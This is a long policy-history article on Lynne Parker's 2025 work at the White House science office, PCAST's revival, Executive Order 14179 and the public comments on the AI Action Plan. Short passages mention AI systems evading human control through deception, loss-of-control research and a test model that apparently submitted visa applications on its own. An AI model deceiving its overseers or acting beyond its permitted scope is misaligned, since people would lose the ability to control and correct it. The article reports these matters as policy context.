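# Lynne Parker's 2025 return to the White House science office and the making of the US AI Action Plan

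## Parker's federal AI work and stated views before 2025

Lynne Parker is an American roboticist who worked on federal policy for artificial intelligence (AI) under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden. In January 2025 she returned to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) as principal deputy director, its second-ranking post, and as executive director of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). She left that August. During those months President Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI and signed one of his own, and the White House published an AI Action Plan. Parker said little in public during this period, so her much fuller earlier record is the best guide to what she thought about AI when she took the job.

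### OSTP, PCAST and the limits of advice

Congress created OSTP in 1976, after President Nixon abolished the White House's previous science advisory structure. As Blevins explained in *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2023), an overview for the Congressional Research Service, the office advises the president on science and technology, helps the budget office review agencies' research spending, and coordinates research policy across the government. Much of that coordination happens in the National Science and Technology Council, a cabinet-level body. OSTP staff chair or co-chair most of its committees. The Senate confirms OSTP's director. The office is small, with $7.96 million from Congress for fiscal year 2023.

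PCAST brings in people from outside government to advise the president on policy that affects science, technology and innovation. A 1990 executive order created it, and a later order by President Obama gave it its current form. OSTP staff run its operations, and the Department of Energy funds it. PCAST rests on an executive order rather than a statute like OSTP's, so a president can restructure it without asking Congress.

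Regulators can fine companies or keep products off the market within the fields Congress has assigned to them, but neither body has those powers. OSTP can influence how agencies use their own powers. In January 2020, for example, it proposed ten principles for agencies to follow when they wrote rules for AI in the private sector. The principles did not bind companies, but according to VentureBeat's *White House urges federal agencies and European allies to avoid overregulation*, an agency that wanted to regulate AI would have to show that its rule fitted them and submit it to the White House office that reviews regulations.

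In October 2022, two months after leaving the White House, Parker commented on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a document with no legal force that OSTP had just published. Rascon, a reporter for the trade publication MeriTalk, quoted her as saying that it lacked "teeth" but would still have a "ripple effect" because the White House has a "bully pulpit" from which to suggest approaches to industry and agencies.

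### From robot teams to the National AI Initiative Office

Parker built AI systems for some two decades before she advised a president on them. Her 1994 doctoral dissertation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented ALLIANCE, a software architecture that lets several robots cooperate on a mission. She tested it on three small wheeled rovers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Lynne Parker Biography* credits her with the world's first doctoral dissertation on multi-robot systems. After her doctorate, she did research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and joined the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, in 2002.

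Her policy work began at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic research. She directed its Division of Information and Intelligent Systems from 2015 to 2017, according to Tennessee Tech's *Alumni Q&A* (2023). The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), the first federal strategy for AI research, lists her and Jason Matheny, of the intelligence agencies' research arm, as co-chairs of the task force that wrote it. The government was then spending about $1.1 billion a year on unclassified AI research, and the task force wanted that money to go where industry was unlikely to invest. Its seven priorities included long-term research, the ethical and legal effects of AI, safety and security, and shared datasets.

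Parker moved to OSTP in August 2018 as assistant director for artificial intelligence, on loan from her university. On 11 February 2019 President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, which launched the American AI Initiative. The order directed agencies to prioritize AI research in their budgets, open more government data and computing power to researchers, help develop technical standards, and train workers. Parker held OSTP's AI post at the time, but that alone does not show how much of the order was her work.

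Parker helped to write the 2019 update to the Obama-era AI research plan, Federal News Network reported when she left in 2022. A few months before the update came out, the same outlet reported her telling an audience in Washington that the Trump administration was "very pleased with the gist" of the old plan and that the task force wanted only some tweaks. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019) kept all seven priorities and added an eighth, on partnerships with companies, universities and allies. Nearly 50 people and organisations had commented on the old plan, and none had asked the government to drop a priority. The update deliberately left out regulation. Michael Kratsios, then a technology adviser to Trump and later Parker's superior as director of OSTP, signed the covering letter. When she left,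 Parker told Federal News Network that the 2019 strategy had "kicked off a lot of federal and national activity".

By January 2020 Parker was deputy chief technology officer of the United States, under Kratsios, the chief technology officer. Later that year Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The act created the National AI Initiative Office inside OSTP and set up a task force to plan a national AI research resource. It also directed NIST to write a framework for managing the risks of AI, which NIST published in January 2023.

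Parker became the office's founding director, but accounts differ on when. A 2021 Associated Press profile dates her appointment to the last days of the first Trump administration, whereas *White House A.I. director says U.S. should model Europe's approach to regulation* (Reilly, 2021), a Fortune article, describes it as a promotion under Biden. The Trump White House opened the office in January 2021, which favours the earlier date. Biden's team kept her on. *Testimony of Lynne E. Parker* (Parker, 2023), her statement to the Senate on federal use of AI, lists her three OSTP posts as assistant director, deputy chief technology officer and founding director.

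Parker's office coordinated research, education, workforce training and outreach, but it had no authority over how agencies used AI in their own work. The Associated Press called her "America's first AI czar", which overstated her power. She told the senators that no single body was responsible for leading agencies in the practical governance of AI, and she asked Congress to create one.

Parker's reasoning is clearest on the research resource, a proposed national stock of computing power, data and test environments, shared among researchers who do not work for a large technology company or a rich university. The Manufacturing Leadership Council's *Lynne E. Parker, Ph.D*, a speaker's biography, lists her as co-chair of the task force, and Federal News Network says she led it jointly with the National Science Foundation. She argued that only "a limited few researchers" had a route into AI research,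 and that the country would lose its lead if it drew on so small a part of its talent. The task force delivered an interim report in May 2022 and its final plan in January 2023, after she had left. It could plan the resource but not pay for it, and in May 2023 Parker was still asking Congress to authorise and fund it.

She announced her departure in August 2022. In a statement carried by FedScoop's *White House deputy CTO and national AI director Lynne Parker to step down* (2022), she said she was proud of the work done "over three Administrations, together with colleagues from across government, academia, and industry". Back in Knoxville, she directed the AI Tennessee Initiative, a University of Tennessee programme that worked with local industry and community groups to build up AI research, teaching and job training across the state.

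### Her views on regulation

Parker's best-known remark from the first Trump administration was about the January 2020 principles: "We purposely wanted to avoid top-down, one-size-fits-all, blanket regulations," a quote Governing (2020) took from the Associated Press. The accompanying draft memo to agencies was blunter, warning them against a "precautionary approach" that would hold AI to an "impossibly high standard", as quoted in the Southeast Missourian's *WH proposes guidelines for regulating use of AI*. The memo's wording is the budget office's, and nothing links Parker personally to it.

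On the same press call, an official urged Europe to adopt the American principles as its framework. Big Innovation Centre's *The White House warns European allies not to overregulate AI* attributes the remark to Parker. VentureBeat, whose reporter was on the call, prints it right after a quotation from Kratsios and names no new speaker, so the attribution is uncertain.

Under Biden she spoke about Europe quite differently. In mid-2021 she told the Associated Press that she was looking closely at European efforts to limit risky applications. At a Fortune conference in Boston that November, she was asked whether the United States should have a vision for AI regulation similar to the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. According to the headline of Reilly's article, she said the country should model its approach on Europe's, and Reilly paraphrased her as calling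 this "a must". Her quoted words are milder. She called the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, "a very good comprehensive approach that the U.S. should consider".

Parker argued in that interview that a patchwork of different rules does not help innovation. But she said that people will not use a technology they do not trust, and that trust can come partly through governance, so "the right regulation can actually spur innovation". She also wanted democracies to regulate consistently. She played down party differences. Some politicians worry more about harm and others about losing the benefits, but she saw people on all sides who accepted the need to balance innovation with governance.

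Parker's views may have partly changed between 2020 and 2021, but in both years she was speaking for an administration, and the two administrations wanted different things. Ryan Calo, a law and technology scholar at the University of Washington, guessed in 2021 that she fitted better with Biden's White House because she believed in expertise, though she later went back to work for Trump. Her statements after August 2022, when she no longer spoke for a White House, deserve more weight.

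By October 2022, Parker favored regulating AI sector by sector. In remarks that month, which Rascon reported, she argued that "an overarching approach that tries to treat all AI the same" would fail because the uses are too varied. She wanted the agencies that already regulate particular fields to decide what rules AI needed there. This is close to her 2020 objection to blanket rules. It is harder to reconcile with her praise for a comprehensive European law, unless she liked that law for its focus on risky applications.

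Parker's Senate testimony of 16 May 2023 supports that reading. She asked for a "risk-based approach" to the government's own AI, arguing that a program for predicting hurricane paths does not raise the same concerns as one that affects a person's rights or access to services. Several of her ten recommendations would have created obligations for federal agencies. She wanted Congress to require every agency to use NIST's risk framework when it designs, buys or runs an AI system, to publish an AI strategy and keep it current, and to hire a chief AI officer. A council of those officers, led jointly by the budget office and her old office at OSTP, would coordinate the work. She also wanted money for agencies to try new uses of AI, and said the lack of government-wide guidance was slowing responsible adoption. She proposed no obligations for the companies that build AI models, but the hearing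 was about AI in government.

### The risks she named

Most of the dangers Parker discussed come from people misusing AI or from systems that work unfairly. In 2021 she told the Associated Press that the government had to avoid "disadvantaging certain people" and biased outcomes. She spoke several times about authoritarian states, especially China, that use AI to watch and repress their citizens. At the Fortune conference she also mentioned cyberattacks and argued that privacy technology could help democracies compete. She said China has huge amounts of data, but methods that let researchers learn from data without exposing the people in it would allow democracies to make better use of their data together.

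Parker was fairly relaxed about opaque AI systems. She asked how anyone can trust a system without knowing how it reaches its decisions, then compared AI with medicines that doctors prescribe because they work, without fully understanding why. She thought a deep explanation might be unnecessary when nobody's life or civil rights are at stake. She acknowledged that the most accurate systems were often the hardest to understand, and hoped that research would remove this trade-off.

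Parker talked more about jobs once she was in Tennessee. The first message on her slides for an October 2023 talk, *Accelerating AI's Positive Impact through Transdisciplinary & Regional Research Collaboration* (Parker 2023), was that people who can use AI in their work "will thrive". The next month, Carolyn Krause reported in the Oak Ridger, a local newspaper, that Parker had warned that AI would replace people in jobs that computers do more efficiently, that it would produce deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video), and that authoritarian governments would use it for surveillance and to suppress dissent. Parker also cited better health care, personalised learning and safer consumer products as benefits.

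Parker does not mention human extinction or people losing control of AI systems in any of these interviews or in the Senate testimony, and no such statement by her from before 2025 has come to light. The nearest thing is a public lecture she gave in Oak Ridge. The abstract, published by the Friends of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, includes the questions of whether countries will have AI armies and how to make sure that AI "does not lead to a dystopian future". About 125 people attended, but the organisers did not record the talk.

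The 2016 research plan discusses loss of control over AI in one paragraph. It says that AI systems might eventually become capable of "recursive self-improvement", in which software makes substantial changes to its own code. It calls for research on ways to check that such a system still follows its designers' original goals, to confine it during testing, to let it infer what its users value, and to give it values that would provably survive its own modifications. The 2019 update repeats the paragraph and adds that methods for containing AI must scale with its capability. As co-chair in 2016, Parker shared responsibility for a plan that treated loss of control as a suitable subject for publicly funded research. However, a task force drawn from more than a dozen agencies and offices wrote the plan, so it is weak evidence of how likely or urgent she thought the danger was.

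## The January 2025 appointment and the council Parker was to run

On 22 December 2024, four weeks before he took office, President-elect Trump announced that Parker would become executive director of PCAST, the president's council of mostly outside science advisers, and counselor to the director of OSTP. In the same statement, he chose Michael Kratsios, her superior in the first Trump administration, to direct OSTP and serve as assistant to the president for science and technology, the formal title of the president's science adviser. Sriram Krishnan, who had worked at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was to be OSTP's senior policy adviser for AI. Axios noted that Parker had announced her retirement from the University of Tennessee earlier that year.

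Trump had already picked David Sacks, a venture capitalist, in early December to lead PCAST and fill a new White House post for AI and cryptocurrency policy (McKenzie, 2024, *Tech VC to be Trump’s PCAST Chair, AI and Crypto ‘Czar’*). In the later statement, quoted by KnoxTNToday, Trump presented Parker and the others as a team "working in conjunction with" Sacks and said PCAST would advise his administration "on critical issues like Artificial Intelligence". Parker had spent four years on AI policy at OSTP, so she was an obvious choice to run a council with that role.

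An association of public research universities welcomed the choice of Kratsios and Parker, saying they "recognize the importance of science". Physics World's *Trump nominates AI experts for key science positions* reported the statement and noted that scientists had received other Trump nominations less warmly. Analysts it cited expected the picks to reflect Trump's interest in AI, perhaps at the expense of scientific research. The magazine also called Parker's PCAST job a new position, which looks like a mistake. A staff list that OSTP (2023) published under Biden includes a deputy executive director of PCAST, which suggests there was also an executive director.

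### Three titles, one job

News reports of the December announcement give Parker two titles, neither of which is principal deputy director. No announcement explaining that third title has been found. She probably held it from the start or soon after, because ExecutiveGov describes an eight-month stint as principal deputy director and she left in August. OpenSanctions, a database that republishes official records on public officeholders, has an entry from the government's listing of political and executive posts. The entry lists all three titles as a single position held by Parker.

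One possible reason for the extra title is timing. Kratsios could advise the president without Senate approval but needed it to become OSTP's director (McKenzie, 2024, *Trump Names Nominees for OSTP and DOD R&D*). Until the Senate voted, the office needed someone senior who already knew how it worked. When she left, Parker wrote in a post that MeriTalk quoted that she had returned with one goal, to "help the Office hit the ground running". Her statement fits this explanation but does not confirm it.

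As principal deputy director, Parker ranked second only to Kratsios, but the title did not automatically make her his stand-in. Shortly before he left office, Biden issued a memorandum setting out who should act as director when the post was empty, published in the Federal Register as *Designation of Officials of the Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2025). It lists the associate directors first, then the chief of staff, and then the deputy directors, including any principal deputy. Trump could choose someone else or replace the memorandum. Parker's rank alone therefore does not show that she ran OSTP before Kratsios was in place.

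Counselor to the director is an adviser's title, and no known source describes separate duties attached to it. As executive director of PCAST, Parker would normally have managed the OSTP staff who organise the council's meetings and help its members produce reports. She would not have decided the council's recommendations. She also could not have been a member, because the executive order that recreated PCAST in January 2025 reserves its federal seats for other officials.

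### Executive Order 14177

Trump signed that order, Executive Order 14177, on 23 January 2025, the same day as his order on AI, Executive Order 14179. It allows PCAST up to 24 members (Federal Register, 2025). The science adviser and the special adviser for AI and crypto are members by virtue of their White House jobs, and they serve as co-chairs. If the science adviser also directs OSTP, he may add the US chief technology officer. The president appoints all other members from outside the federal government, and the co-chairs can make up to two of these appointees vice chairs.

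Earlier presidents had given outsiders a larger part in running the council. The Biden White House's *President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* describes one or two outside co-chairs as the tradition, and Biden had two, alongside his science adviser. FedScoop's *Trump re-establishes PCAST, says it will pursue science without ‘ideological agendas’* puts the limit on Biden's council at 26 members. That limit must have been raised, since Thomas, Ambrose and Schwarber reported that Biden's September 2021 appointments brought the council to 30.

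PCAST's main job under the order is to advise the president on science, technology, education and innovation. It must meet regularly, answer requests from the president or the co-chairs, and collect ideas from researchers, companies, universities, state and local governments and nonprofits. It also advises the National Science and Technology Council on request. PCAST serves as two advisory panels that Congress provided for by law, one on high-performance computing and one on nanotechnology, so those panels have no outside members when PCAST has none.

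The Department of Energy still pays for the council and provides administrative and technical help. Members get travel expenses but no salary. The co-chairs can request security clearances for members so that the council can advise on classified subjects. The order revoked Biden's January 2021 order, which had set up the previous council, and said the new one would end after two years unless the president extended it.

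Trump opened the order by arguing that the country's security depended on "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and he named AI, quantum computing and advanced biotechnology as the fields that mattered. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025), a fact sheet issued with the order, likewise describes the council's task as promoting American competitiveness in critical and emerging technologies.

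In the next paragraph of the order, Trump complained that "ideological dogmas" in science had put group identity above individual achievement, enforced conformity and brought politics into the scientific method, costing science public trust. He gave no examples and did not tell the council to investigate the problem, which the sections on its functions do not mention. The practical change was in the subjects he wanted advice on. Biden had asked his council about the environment and racial equity, among other things, FedScoop noted, whereas Trump listed the economy, workers and national and homeland security, followed by "other topics". No comment by Parker on the complaint has come to light.

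### A council without outside members

Trump appointed nobody from outside government to the council for the next fourteen months. According to the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026), he named its "first members" on 25 March 2026. Parker had left seven months earlier. While she was executive director, PCAST consisted at most of its two co-chairs and the chief technology officer, all of whom already worked for the president.

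Such delays are common, though this one was long. Biden named most of his council members eight months after taking office. In Trump's first term the council was inactive for nearly three years. In December 2024 McKenzie contrasted that with Trump's quick choice of Sacks to lead it, but the other members were not named as quickly.

No PCAST meeting or report from Parker's tenure has come to light either. The best evidence that there was none is a letter to Kratsios and Sacks dated 19 February 2026, in which Members of Congress (2026) wrote that they could find no recent public record of the council's progress or membership. They also pointed out that OSTP's published list of the administration's 2025 achievements in science and technology did not mention PCAST. OSTP had good reason to include the council if it had done anything worth reporting.

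Most of the letter argues against the president's proposed 2026 budget, which would have cut federal research spending by 22 percent, and an idle science council helped the writers' case. Their statement that the newest PCAST material on OSTP's website dated from 2021 is misleading, because Biden's council was still publishing reports in early 2025. The gap probably reflects what the new administration kept online. Their main point holds up, because the White House confirmed in its announcement five weeks later that there had been no earlier appointments. The writers had also asked for a formal report on the council's plans. No published reply has come to light, and there is no evidence that the letter hastened the appointments.

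Parker may have done preparatory work, such as looking for candidates or drafting an agenda, but there is no public record of it. None of the achievements that MeriTalk selected from her farewell post concerned PCAST. Her PCAST title, which Trump listed first in his announcement, seems to have mattered least in practice, and any influence she had in 2025 must have come through her work at OSTP.

Trump extended the council through Executive Order 14354 of 29 September 2025, before he had appointed any outside members, according to the Federal Register's editors. Presidents usually renew advisory committees in batches every two years, and Biden signed the previous batch of renewals on 29 September 2023. The council's new end date is therefore probably 30 September 2027, about eight months after the original one.

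### The members Trump appointed in 2026

The first 13 appointees come mostly from the top of the technology industry. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, listed them:

| Field | Members |
|---|---|
| Computing, chips and internet companies | Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Sergey Brin (Google), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Lisa Su (AMD), Larry Ellison and Safra Catz (Oracle), Michael Dell (Dell Technologies) |
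| Venture capital | Marc Andreessen (Andreessen Horowitz) |
| Nuclear energy | Jacob DeWitte (Oklo), Bob Mumgaard (Commonwealth Fusion Systems) |
| Other start-ups | David Friedberg (agricultural technology), Fred Ehrsam (cryptocurrency and neurotechnology) |
| Universities | John Martinis (physicist, University of California, Santa Barbara) |

Company executives have always sat on PCAST, but seldom in this proportion or at this level. Taylor found that eight of the 15 people who served in Trump's first term were university scientists and only two were chief executives. The other five ran research divisions or were chief technology officers. The councils of Clinton, Bush, Obama and Biden had a similar mix. Of the new appointees, only Su and Dell had served before. The balance could still change. The White House said more appointments would follow "in the near future", and the council, with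 13 outsiders and two co-chairs, had room for at least eight more people.

Scientific societies objected to the list. In *Trump Appoints Tech Moguls to PCAST* (2026), FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science associations, warned that the council would put technological interests ahead of scientific ones. It counted four members with doctorates and two women, and doubted that people with "minimal experience in science, research, or policy" could do the job. In *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026), the American Educational Research Association made the milder point that the list favoured AI and quantum technology, whereas earlier councils had covered the full breadth of science.

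FABBS had something to lose, since Biden's council had taken a close interest in its members' fields. Its remark about experience goes too far, because Martinis is a Nobel laureate and the National Academy of Engineering's *NAE Members Appointed to President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) identifies Brin, Huang and Su as members of the academy. The complaint about breadth is harder to answer, because nobody on the list works mainly in medicine, climate science or the social sciences, and a president would have to seek advice on a pandemic elsewhere.

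Kratsios and Sacks defended the council by describing its purpose. In a post quoted by Scientific American (2026), Kratsios said that it "unites America's brightest minds" and would look at what emerging technologies mean for American workers and how the country can stay ahead. Sacks said its recommendations would ensure that America "leads—and wins" in AI and other advanced technologies. Neither explained why so few academics were on the list. The choice does fit Executive Order 14177's goal of technological dominance, for which the people who run the leading technology companies are natural advisers, though they also stand to gain or lose money from the advice.

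Accounts of Sacks's position differ. A senior White House adviser said in Fox Business's *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council* that Sacks would keep his AI and crypto duties, while AERA wrote in April that he had "most recently" served in the AI and crypto post, as if he had left it. This matters a little because Executive Order 14177 gives the second co-chair's seat to whoever holds that post.

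Parker's old post appears to have stayed empty. FABBS reported in April 2026 that the White House had announced no new leadership since she left, and no later announcement of a successor has been found.

### A first assignment on AI risk

The council received a substantial assignment on AI in October 2026. The request came from the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. At its first official meeting on 15 October, it agreed to commission a PCAST report on the risks of AI, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported for Semafor. The report is to cover three areas:

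- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, meaning those that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends
- "model control and accountability"

Clayton confirmed the next day that the meeting had set up a risk study, according to Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026). Stan (2026) added in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the meeting had not discussed new laws or rules. The task force's first case had involved an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications, which may help explain the interest in control.

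That third area comes closest to the danger of people losing control of AI systems. Parker did not raise that danger in her interviews or Senate testimony before 2025. She had left the government fourteen months before the task force asked for the study, and nothing connects her with it. The members who will write the study include Zuckerberg, whose company develops AI models, and Huang and Su, whose companies sell the chips that run them.

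By 5 December 2026 the report did not appear to have come out. The task force has until mid-February 2027, 120 days from its first meeting, to settle how the government should handle AI, but no separate deadline for PCAST has been found. Meanwhile the task force has pressed ahead with a nonbinding accord between the White House and AI companies. On 3 December its leaders and company heads agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quoted Semafor. The companies have until the end of December to hire outside safety auditors.

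## Executive Order 14179 and the request for public ideas

President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", on 23 January 2025, the same day he recreated PCAST. The order, which fills less than two pages of the Federal Register, set the terms for OSTP's main work on AI over the next six months, including a public consultation that drew more than 10,000 comments.

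### What Trump ordered

The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) opens with a statement of purpose, in which Trump credits free markets, research institutions and entrepreneurs with America's lead in AI. He argues that keeping the lead requires AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", but does not explain what would count as either. Section 2, a single sentence, makes it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump did not define dominance, so his officials had a lot of room to decide which policies served it. Section 3 uses the legal definition of AI that Biden had also used.

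Section 4 gave three presidential advisers 180 days, until 22 July, to write an action plan for achieving the policy. Section 5 required the same advisers to review all agency actions taken under Executive Order 14110 and identify any that were inconsistent with the policy or might "present obstacles" to it. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, as far as the law allowed, and grant exemptions while slower changes were being made.

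The review was therefore a search for obstacles. The order does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". Officials could keep a safety measure if they thought it helped national security, but Trump did not ask them to consider what harm it prevented.

Section 5 also gave the budget office 60 days to revise two Biden-era memoranda, in coordination with the president's science adviser. M-24-10 covered how agencies use AI, and M-24-18 covered how they buy it. The office replaced them on 3 April 2025, ten days after the deadline, with M-25-21 on AI use and M-25-22 on buying it. M-25-21 merged the categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into one, "high-impact" AI, which agencies must still test before they deploy it. Agencies kept their chief AI officers, and the larger ones had to publish an AI strategy. M-25-22 favours American products and warns against depending on a single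 supplier.

The rules for the government's own AI changed less than the order's tone suggested. In her 2023 testimony, Parker had asked Congress for both chief AI officers and agency strategies. Her office took part in the revision through the science adviser, but no known record connects her with the drafting.

### What had already lapsed

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office through Executive Order 14148, which rescinded a long list of Biden's actions. The editors' notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, a copy of the relevant part of the US Code, trace the revocation to section 2(ggg) of that order. People often attribute the revocation to Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed three days later. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, made this mistake in an otherwise useful article on the AI Action Plan.

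The wording of Executive Order 14179 is partly responsible for confusion about what it revoked. Trump writes in the statement of purpose that the order "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives". But Executive Order 14110 was already gone, and section 5 refers to it as "the revoked Executive Order 14110". That section leaves it to agencies to undo individual policies.

Executive Order 14148 removed the duties that rested on Biden's instructions alone. Guidance that agencies had already published and bodies such as the AI Safety Institute remained, and their future depended on the review under Executive Order 14179.

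The most important safety duty to lapse applied to companies developing the largest models. Biden had imposed it under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) reported that developers had to give the government the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave. They also had to report on current and planned training of such models.

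The duty covered what the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) calls dual-use foundation models. These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden gave three examples of such tasks:

- helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
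- finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks
- evading human control through deception

Owners of large computing clusters also had to report, according to the law firm Covington (2023), which expected the rules on models not to affect most AI systems. In a message to Congress (U.S. House of Representatives, *House Document 118-75*), Biden described further record-keeping on foreign customers of American cloud services, including those who use the services to train large models.

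Developers did not need permission to release a model under any of this, but the government lost the right to know what the largest developers were training and what their tests had found. It still had voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which had promised NIST access to major new models before and after release.

In June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before wider release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Executive Order 14110. However, developers can decline to take part, and the order is mainly about cybersecurity.

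### Who had to write the plan

Trump assigned the action plan to the assistant to the president for science and technology, the special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser. Inside Global Tech (2025), a Covington blog, identified them as Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Michael Waltz. They had to coordinate with the president's economic and domestic policy advisers, the budget director, and the heads of any agencies that Kratsios and Waltz considered relevant.

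That list includes none of Parker's three posts. It also omits OSTP and PCAST, because Trump addressed Kratsios by his White House title and not as OSTP's future director. The plan is commonly described as a task for OSTP, which is fair as an account of who did the work, but the order gave Parker no role. Any work she did on the plan was at the request of Kratsios or his colleagues.

### The request of 6 February

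OSTP held a public consultation, although Trump's order did not call for one. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) appeared in the Federal Register on 6 February. The national coordination office of the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) programme issued it for OSTP. The notice listed a member of that office's staff as the contact and did not mention Parker.

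Anyone could send comments of up to 15 pages by 15 March. The notice listed 20 topics and invited comments on others. Many, such as chips, data centres, energy and export controls, concerned the industry's growth. The list also included risks, regulation and governance, technical and safety standards, and "explainability and assurance of AI model outputs", which means understanding why a model gives an answer and checking that the answer is reliable.

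People who worried about safety therefore had an obvious place to say so, but OSTP had already settled the plan's aim. In the notice, it said Executive Order 14110 had "hampered" companies and promised that the plan would spare them "unnecessarily burdensome requirements". It asked which actions would best sustain American dominance and left no clear opening to question that goal.

OSTP also promised commenters very little, saying only that officials would take their comments "into consideration". *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agency writing a regulation must consider the public's comments before it issues the final version. A request for information carries no such duty, so the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, was too hopeful when it told readers of its *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial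 Intelligence Action Plan* that they were entitled to a "reasoned response". Commenters also had to agree that the government could reuse their text without attribution, so an idea from a submission could appear in the plan with no sign of where it came from.

Parker's only known public comment on the request is in the White House's *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), a notice published while the consultation was open. She said the administration was committed to making the country "the undeniable leader in AI technology". She called the plan "the first step in securing and advancing American AI dominance" and said she looked forward to "incorporating the public's comments and innovative ideas".

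Parker had long talked about American leadership, but the word "dominance" comes directly from Trump's order. She did not mention risks, safety standards or assurance, though all three were on the list of topics. She also left out trust, the basis of her 2021 case for regulation. She did not repeat the complaint about burdensome requirements, which appears unattributed elsewhere in the notice.

Parker's two sentences in the notice are weak evidence of her own views, because press offices often draft or edit such quotations and an official notice is not the place for a rounded view of AI policy. They show that she was willing to present the administration's goal in its own language, but not whether her earlier views had changed. The notice also shows that she was principal deputy director by mid-March.

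### The comments

The coordination office published the responses on 24 April 2025. NITRD counted 10,068 after its staff removed duplicates and off-topic submissions. Earlier reports gave lower figures, such as the 8,755 that the law firm Mintz (2025) counted in March, probably because some comments sent by email or post were not yet in the public total. The commenters included Paul McCartney, New York's governor Kathy Hochul and OpenAI's Sam Altman, according to Tech Brew's *Everybody has opinions on Trump’s forthcoming AI Action Plan* (2025).

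This time Kratsios spoke for OSTP, calling the response a sign of "the deep interest Americans have in the future of AI" in a White House release (2025). The release said the comment period was seven weeks long, but the period had lasted just over five.

Five days later, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a science and technology policy think tank, published the first large analysis, *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). IFP used AI to extract recommendations from every submission and sort them by topic. Individuals sent 9,313 of the comments, about 93 percent. Around 95 percent of these concerned copyright, often its effect on artists, and over 90 percent were very short and negative, with little policy detail.

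Part of that volume may have come from organised campaigns. In a study of comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests, Tran and colleagues reproduce two nearly identical letters in which an animation artist and a small-business owner accuse OpenAI and Google of seeking "special carve outs in copyright law". The study does not identify the request that the letters answered, but the accusation fits the submissions both companies made in March 2025. Form letters still come from people who cared enough to send them, but they make the total a poor measure of how many people thought about the plan independently.

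IFP found most of the detailed policy ideas in 721 submissions from organisations, which yielded 4,784 recommendations. A recommendation could fall under several topics. Infrastructure came up in 1,129, security in 721, talent and education in 662, and evidence of risks in 605. The last group included proposals to require tests by developers or outside auditors, set up incident reporting systems, or give the AI Safety Institute more money and authority. Companies developing the most advanced models tended to avoid that topic and focus on infrastructure, deregulation and America's position abroad.

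*The People Have Spoken*, a 2025 Harvard Kennedy School working paper by Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, combined a close reading of 45 submissions with an AI classification of all 10,068. The researchers first compared two language models, which agreed on the type of commenter about 99 percent of the time and on the commenter's outlook about 85 percent of the time. They then used the cheaper model to assign each comment up to two of six outlooks, such as "accelerationist" or "safety advocate". They discarded 485 comments as vague, off topic or unserious.

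Their totals need some care because the 9,318 comments they place under "civil society" include those from private individuals, trade associations and large companies outside technology, such as JPMorgan Chase. The 45 submissions they read themselves are better evidence for the contrast they draw between industry and civil society. Agreement between two models is weak evidence of accuracy, since both can make the same mistake.

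### Where the submissions disagreed

Companies disagreed about safety testing with each other as well as with their critics. In the passages Carvão and colleagues quote, Anthropic argued that if there is evidence that AI poses critical national security risks, developers "should be required to test their systems for these risks". It wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute and build up its own ability to evaluate models. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed "onerous regulatory hoops based on speculative fear". It wanted the government to punish people who do harm with AI and leave developers alone until there was evidence of misuse.

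Part of this dispute is about what to do before there is clear evidence of danger. Andreessen Horowitz's approach avoids imposing costs on small companies for dangers that may never appear. It works less well for a danger such as AI helping someone build a biological weapon, where the first clear evidence might be a disaster. Anthropic's proposal covers that case, but the government would have to decide how much evidence justifies compulsory tests, and it may have little evidence without some testing.

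A call for "testing" could mean checking a model for dangerous abilities or checking how a lender's software treats applicants. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of advocacy groups, asked for legally enforceable bias audits because AI had already contributed to wrongful arrests and to people being denied loans and jobs. IBM preferred voluntary assessments of high-risk systems to mandatory outside audits.

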